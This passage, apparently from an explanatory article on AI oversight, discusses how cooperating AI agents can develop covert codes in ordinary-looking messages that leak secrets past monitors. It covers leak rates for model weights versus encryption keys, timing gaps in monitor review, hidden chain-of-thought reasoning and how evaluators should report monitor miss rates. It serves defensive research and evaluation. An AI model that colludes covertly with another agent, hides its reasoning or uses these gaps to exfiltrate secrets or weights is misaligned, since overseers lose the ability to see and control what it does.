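A company can make such a leak impractical by limiting how much text leaves its systems. Suppose it allows one gigabyte a day, or ten million of these messages. Even if every message were covert, only about 2.4 megabytes would leak each day, and a terabyte of weights would take more than 1,100 years. A more efficient code would be faster, but a gigabyte of text can't hold more than a gigabyte of hidden data, so the weights would still take at least 1,000 days to leak, even if the monitor missed every covert message.

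The same limit does not protect a 128-bit key, which would fit in about seven kilobytes of updates, less than a hundred-thousandth of the daily allowance. If an outsider already has an encrypted copy of the weights, leaking the key is enough to expose them. A volume limit therefore protects the weights only as long as no short password or key unlocks them.

A monitor also has fewer chances to catch a small secret. If it flags 5% of covert messages, each independently, a key split across 68 messages will get past it undetected only about 3% of the time. A secret that fits in one message, such as a one-word warning, will get past it 95% of the time.

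A company can also restrict where its agents send messages, which reduces the number of possible receivers. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. Before resuming them, it introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The incident did not involve a covert code, but tighter access controls reduce the harm from leaks that a monitor misses.

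### Which conditions does a deployment supply?

Sol's pairs reached 98.8% under conditions that many deployments supply only in part:

- **Repeated contact.** The same two agents exchanged updates for 60 rounds. An agent that answers one question from each customer never gets a second round, but agents managing a long contract between two companies might get thousands.
- **Memory.** The receiver needed a record of recent rounds. Clearing each agent's conversation after a task won't remove that record if the agents can look up old messages in a shared project log.
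- **Feedback.** Both agents learned whether the receiver had acted on the secret. A deployment supplies this when success depends on something that only one of the agents may know.
- **A cooperating receiver.** The receiver gained from acting correctly and had no reason to report the sender. An agent working for a competitor might also want the secret, but the sender would have less reason to help it.

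Dineen and colleagues give an example that could meet all four conditions. One agent has classified intelligence about enemy positions. Another plans evacuation routes but isn't cleared to see that intelligence. Both earn a reward when people get home safely. The first agent can improve the routes by letting the intelligence affect its messages, and each evacuation provides feedback.

That feedback would be less informative than the scores in the game. If nine routes in ten are safe anyway, the agents learn little from a safe return about whether the planner understood the message. In the sentence game, agents developed working codes when the scores were accurate but not when they were random. Feedback in most workplaces would fall somewhere between the two, and the agents would probably need more rounds than Sol's pairs did.

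Removing memory or feedback would not prevent codes that rely on focal points, such as those in Shirnin and Kudelya's word game. The LessWrong user artkpv considers codes without a shared secret less dangerous because a monitor running the same model may be able to read them. This follows from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. In Sol's games, the key was the history, which the monitor didn't have.

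Some real monitors do have the history. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the system OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents reads whole conversations, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. But it reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends. That may be soon enough to interrupt a leak spread over weeks, but it is too late to stop a secret sent in one message.

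### Two conclusions about different abilities

Karpov concludes from the *NEST* results that hidden reasoning is still too weak to need dedicated monitoring. Dineen and colleagues conclude that screening messages is no longer enough to protect a secret when agents learn from each other. These conclusions could both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

In support of Karpov's view, even the best models he tested failed at mathematics when they had to hide their working. A dedicated monitor costs money and raises false alarms, and if models barely have the ability it is meant to detect, nearly all its alarms will be false. OpenAI's tests of how well models control their written reasoning also support his view. OpenAI took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning to each, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters.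 Leading models often failed to follow these instructions, even though doing so is much simpler than doing a calculation inside an innocent story.

Dineen and colleagues' argument concerns the easier task of passing on a secret the sender already knows, and their sender had 60 rounds to find signals that worked. Dineen and colleagues also got their strongest results from a later generation of models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while Karpov's newest models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They suspect that recent models have crossed a threshold, but their experiment doesn't show that Sol could hide a calculation any better than Opus 4.5.

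Karpov's conclusion is the more likely of the two to become outdated, because AISI's December tests found that related abilities are growing, including the ability to leave specified content out of written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI limited that finding to tests in which the model was explicitly told to leave the content out, and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

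Dineen and colleagues' conclusion applies only to agents that learn from each other while a monitor screens each message separately. Such screening could still work well for agents that meet only once. In the setting they studied, one well-documented failure is enough to show that screening can't be relied on alone, even if most pairs of agents would never develop a code.

A developer therefore can't infer from poor scores at hidden mathematics that message screening between two agents is reliable, or from a successful two-bit code that a model's chain of thought is full of hidden calculations.

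### Safety arguments with an expiry date

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study of how overseers might lose the ability to tell what AI systems are doing. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on existing research, their own analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken, and concluded that oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act.

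UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, lists four things that overseers can examine: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world and its communication with other AI systems. Dineen and colleagues' results concern communication between AI systems, and Karpov's concern the chain of thought. According to the summary, existing methods largely work well on today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions, with safeguards such as blocking or reversing them, would be enough to prevent harm.

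Taylor explains that action monitoring works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A covert message is a difficult case because it can look like an ordinary update, which the agent is supposed to send.

Current agents usually store memories and exchange messages as text, which a monitor can read even if it misses a code hidden there. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights between sessions. Agents that exchanged such memories wouldn't need a covert code, because the monitor couldn't read any of their messages.

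The study's main recommendation on measurement is that developers should track, report and forecast the properties on which their oversight depends. Its examples include:

- how much a model can work out in one pass through its network, without writing anything down;
- whether training changes the way a model represents concepts internally, which could make tools for reading its internal activity less reliable;
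- how well a model can get past monitors.

Developers should also state which of these properties each safety claim relies on and predict whether those properties will last, so that arguments do not "silently expire". For example, a developer might justify monitoring the chain of thought by citing Opus 4.5's failure to hide mathematical reasoning. If the developer then replaced Opus 4.5 with a newer model, the argument would look as sound as before, but its evidence would be about a model no longer in use. Taylor and colleagues reported in December that some of these properties were weakening faster than expected, only seven months after the original study.

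Taylor also recommends investigating which kinds of monitoring are likely to fail together. Message screening and paraphrasing are one such pair, because a code carried by the meaning of a faithful message can survive both. A limit on volume would not fail for the same reason, so it would complement screening better than a second monitor that reads the same text.

The May study also advises developers to keep logs detailed enough to investigate incidents. Logs could help with covert codes because an investigator can compare messages with what later happened. But logs may also help the receiver. Dineen and colleagues found that early messages already held information the receiver had not learned to extract, and they suggest that secrets might be recovered later from stored conversations. A company may control its own logs but usually not those of the agent on the other side.

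### What an evaluation should report

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. A pass alone is therefore hard to interpret, since the monitor may be good or the test may have been easy.

Griffin and colleagues found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how much the test attempts had been optimised. Evaluators should therefore report how many prompts and scenarios they tried, how they chose among them and whether more effort was still improving the results. The choice of scenario also matters. Few games produced a code in Dineen and colleagues' earlier scenario, so a developer who had stopped there would have had a much more reassuring result.

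Evaluators should say whether the monitor could see earlier messages, the outcomes of past rounds, the agents' reasoning and the secret, and whether it could block a message or only review it later. They should also say how much of the traffic it covered. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats coverage as a separate claim from whether the monitors could detect a rogue agent and whether they can be trusted.

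According to miclchen, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic escaped monitoring. Outsiders can check such figures if a company lets them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI that focused partly on estimating what fraction of agent activity the company monitored. A small percentage can still be a lot of messages. If agents sent a million messages a day, 0.1% would be 1,000, nearly 15 times the number needed to leak a 128-bit key.

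Evaluators should report a monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate at the same setting. UK AISI took a sensible approach when it monitored its own tests for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated the miss rate from examples people had identified by hand, and described its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor could have missed some.

If no pair develops a code in 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 games without a code. The estimate of bits per message also needs an interval. A receiver that gets all 16 test messages right in a single game appears to receive 2 bits from each, but its true accuracy could be as low as 79%, or about 0.9 bits per message.

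To estimate leakage, evaluators should combine the bits per message with the number of messages the deployment allows and what happens after an alert. Suppose a monitor blocks 90% of covert messages and two agents with a working code exchange 20 a day. If the company only discards the blocked messages, about two a day will get through, and at 1.88 bits each, a 128-bit key will leak in about 34 days. If the company separates the agents after the first alert, they will almost never get three messages through, and the key will be safe. In both cases, a secret that fits in one message will get out on the first attempt 10% of the time.
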